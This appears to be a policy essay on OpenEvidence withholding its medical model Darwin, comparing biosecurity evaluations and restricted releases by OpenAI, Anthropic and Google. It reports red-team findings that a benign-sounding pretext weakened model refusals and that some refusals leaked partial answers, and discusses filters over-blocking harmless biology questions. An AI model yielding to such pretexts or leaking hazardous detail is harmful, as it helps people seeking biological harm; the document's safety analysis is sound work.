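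Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, so as a precaution OpenAI treats it as "High" in biology, meaning it might give novices meaningful help with creating known threats. The next level, "Critical", covers helping experts create new threats. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests of that ability. In one test, it had to predict which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.53 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.60.

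A better model is not necessarily better at every part of biology. Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen on the virology test, but it scored 61.6% on a test of rare expert knowledge, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. The two models scored about the same on questions about especially dangerous human pathogens. If progress is this uneven within biology, Darwin's lead in clinical medicine is a poor guide to its knowledge of laboratory virology.

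### Whether the knowledge helps people

Even an expert score on a question set doesn't show that a person could use the answers. Researchers can test this more directly by randomly assigning novices to attempt harmless laboratory tasks with or without an AI model. Such studies need many participants, because few novices complete a difficult procedure. If 5% would succeed without AI and 10% with it, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

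*n* = 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

A smaller study could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. OpenAI considers laboratory studies alongside its question sets, and says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI wrote in its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied stronger safeguards anyway.

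Help from AI models may matter more to people with some training. Three SecureBio researchers spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The models usually explained concepts but withheld practical detail. The researchers thought this would limit how much the models helped novices, but that an experienced person could still benefit from advice on research direction. They also found that giving an innocent-sounding reason for a request could weaken a refusal, and that some refusals still contained part of the answer.

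OpenEvidence requires Darwin's users to hold an academic position. This keeps out most novices, but the people who qualify are better able to use high-level advice, and the credentials that establish their expertise don't show how they intend to use it.

Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argue that a claim about AI and biological risk needs a sound account of how the model would increase the risk and a robust test of that account. OpenEvidence has begun to give such an account by naming fields of knowledge and possible harms, but it has not said who might misuse Darwin or which step the model would make easier.

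A developer can still act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before choosing safeguards. OpenEvidence could defend its restriction in the same way, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access later but can't take back what users have already learned.

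### Similar models that anyone can use

The obvious objection to restricting Darwin is that the comparison models, which scored above 99% on the same MedQA questions, are widely available. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in biology, as with Astra, and OpenAI released the model in July with safeguards. According to Forkast, Anthropic lets the public use another, Claude Fable 5, but sends questions about virology, toxicology, and molecular or drug design to Opus 5, a less capable model.

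OpenEvidence could point to Darwin's lead of 8 to 13 points over these models on the harder benchmarks, but that lead is in clinical tasks, and some of it may come from Darwin's search engine or from how the company ran the comparison. Anthropic's safeguards may also have contributed by diverting some of the benchmark questions about poisons, viruses or drugs from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 5, in which case Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. It is unclear whether this happened.

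A better defense of the restriction is that Darwin may lack safeguards that other models have. Access should depend on how much danger Darwin would add to what people can already get elsewhere. If it answers questions that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses, it adds danger even if its knowledge is no greater than Sol's. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent years building filters and testing them against people who try to get around them. If OpenEvidence has not yet done the same for Darwin, it is right to limit access until it has.

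OpenEvidence could also follow Anthropic's approach instead of withholding the whole model, by letting clinicians use Darwin for most questions and sending those about hazardous virology to Osler. This would be difficult because clinicians have good reasons to ask about viruses and poisons. Anthropic itself blocked too much at first. Forkast reports that an update on 7 August 2026 reduced the number of harmless biology questions that Fable 5 passed to the weaker model by about 85%.

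At OpenEvidence's scale, even a very accurate filter would interrupt many legitimate queries. Suppose one in a million of its 40 million monthly queries is dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous queries and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would block about 40,000 legitimate queries each month to stop 38 dangerous ones. The company could reduce the burden by letting verified clinicians appeal, but someone would have to review the appeals quickly enough to help during a patient's visit.

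### Other limited releases that week

Van Weelie compares Darwin's release with two others, by OpenAI and Google, in the first days of September 2026. Both concerned cybersecurity, where the ability to find flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them.

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6 Astra was narrower than the one on Darwin. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI planned to release the model generally and limit only its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, which would go first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. Organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program got Astra first, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it within days.

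In the same week that OpenEvidence withheld Darwin, OpenAI decided that a model with expert-level scores in virology could be released to the public with safeguards. Strong biological knowledge alone, then, did not lead every developer to restrict a model. OpenAI's decision doesn't prove that OpenEvidence was too cautious, since Darwin's safeguards may be weaker.

OpenAI also published its reasons in much more detail. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also reported that, in tests of its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving disallowed cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

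Google's restriction was more like OpenEvidence's, because it covered a whole model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026) announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that access would go first to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and major technology platforms. The program, Fairwind, had more than 650 partners.

Google DeepMind's public *Fairwind Program* page says that Google checks applicants' backgrounds, including their security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may use the model only for defense and academic research. They must limit it to their internal security teams, require secure logins, track who uses it, and not share or resell access. OpenEvidence could adopt nearly all of these rules for Darwin with little change.

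The closest precedent in biology came from OpenAI in April 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Starts Offering a Biology-Tuned LLM* quotes an Ars Technica report that the company limited access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, because it might produce harmful outputs if a user asked for help making a virus more infectious. Only organizations based in the United States could apply. OpenAI thus controlled GPT-Rosalind more tightly than its general-purpose models, which lends some support to OpenEvidence's decision, though how much depends on whether Darwin has similar laboratory knowledge.

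### What OpenEvidence has published about the risk

No safety framework, system card or biological risk test for Darwin was publicly known by early December 2026. The company's published evidence about Darwin consists of its benchmark results and its explanations for the MedQA answers. NOHARM covers the risk of bad advice to a physician, not misuse by someone who wants to hurt people.

OpenEvidence may have run biological tests privately, and it could have good reasons not to publish dangerous questions or answers. OpenAI's system card shows that a developer can publish scores, thresholds and refusal rates without revealing either. In the United States, safeguards for the most advanced models are mostly voluntary, according to the Belfer Center, so companies largely decide how much to reveal.

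The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers work with biosecurity experts and use a tiered risk framework. Managed access means giving a tool only to users the developer has approved. OpenEvidence already has two tiers of users, verified clinicians and approved Darwin users, but it has not published the risk levels that would justify assigning a model to either tier.

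SecureBio's existing tests could supply much of the missing evidence. Darwin's score on the virology questions would show how its laboratory knowledge compares with that of Astra, which is already public. OpenEvidence could run the test with and without Darwin's search to see whether the library adds to the risk. It should also test a version that doesn't refuse questions, since refusals could make the model look less capable than it is.

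SecureBio's BioTIER could be used to test Darwin's safeguards. It has 542 prompts, which experts sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Darwin would need to do well on both groups, because a model that refused everything would be safe from misuse but useless to a doctor treating a viral infection. Publishing the required scores in advance would make the promised validation of Darwin's safeguards a condition that outsiders could check.
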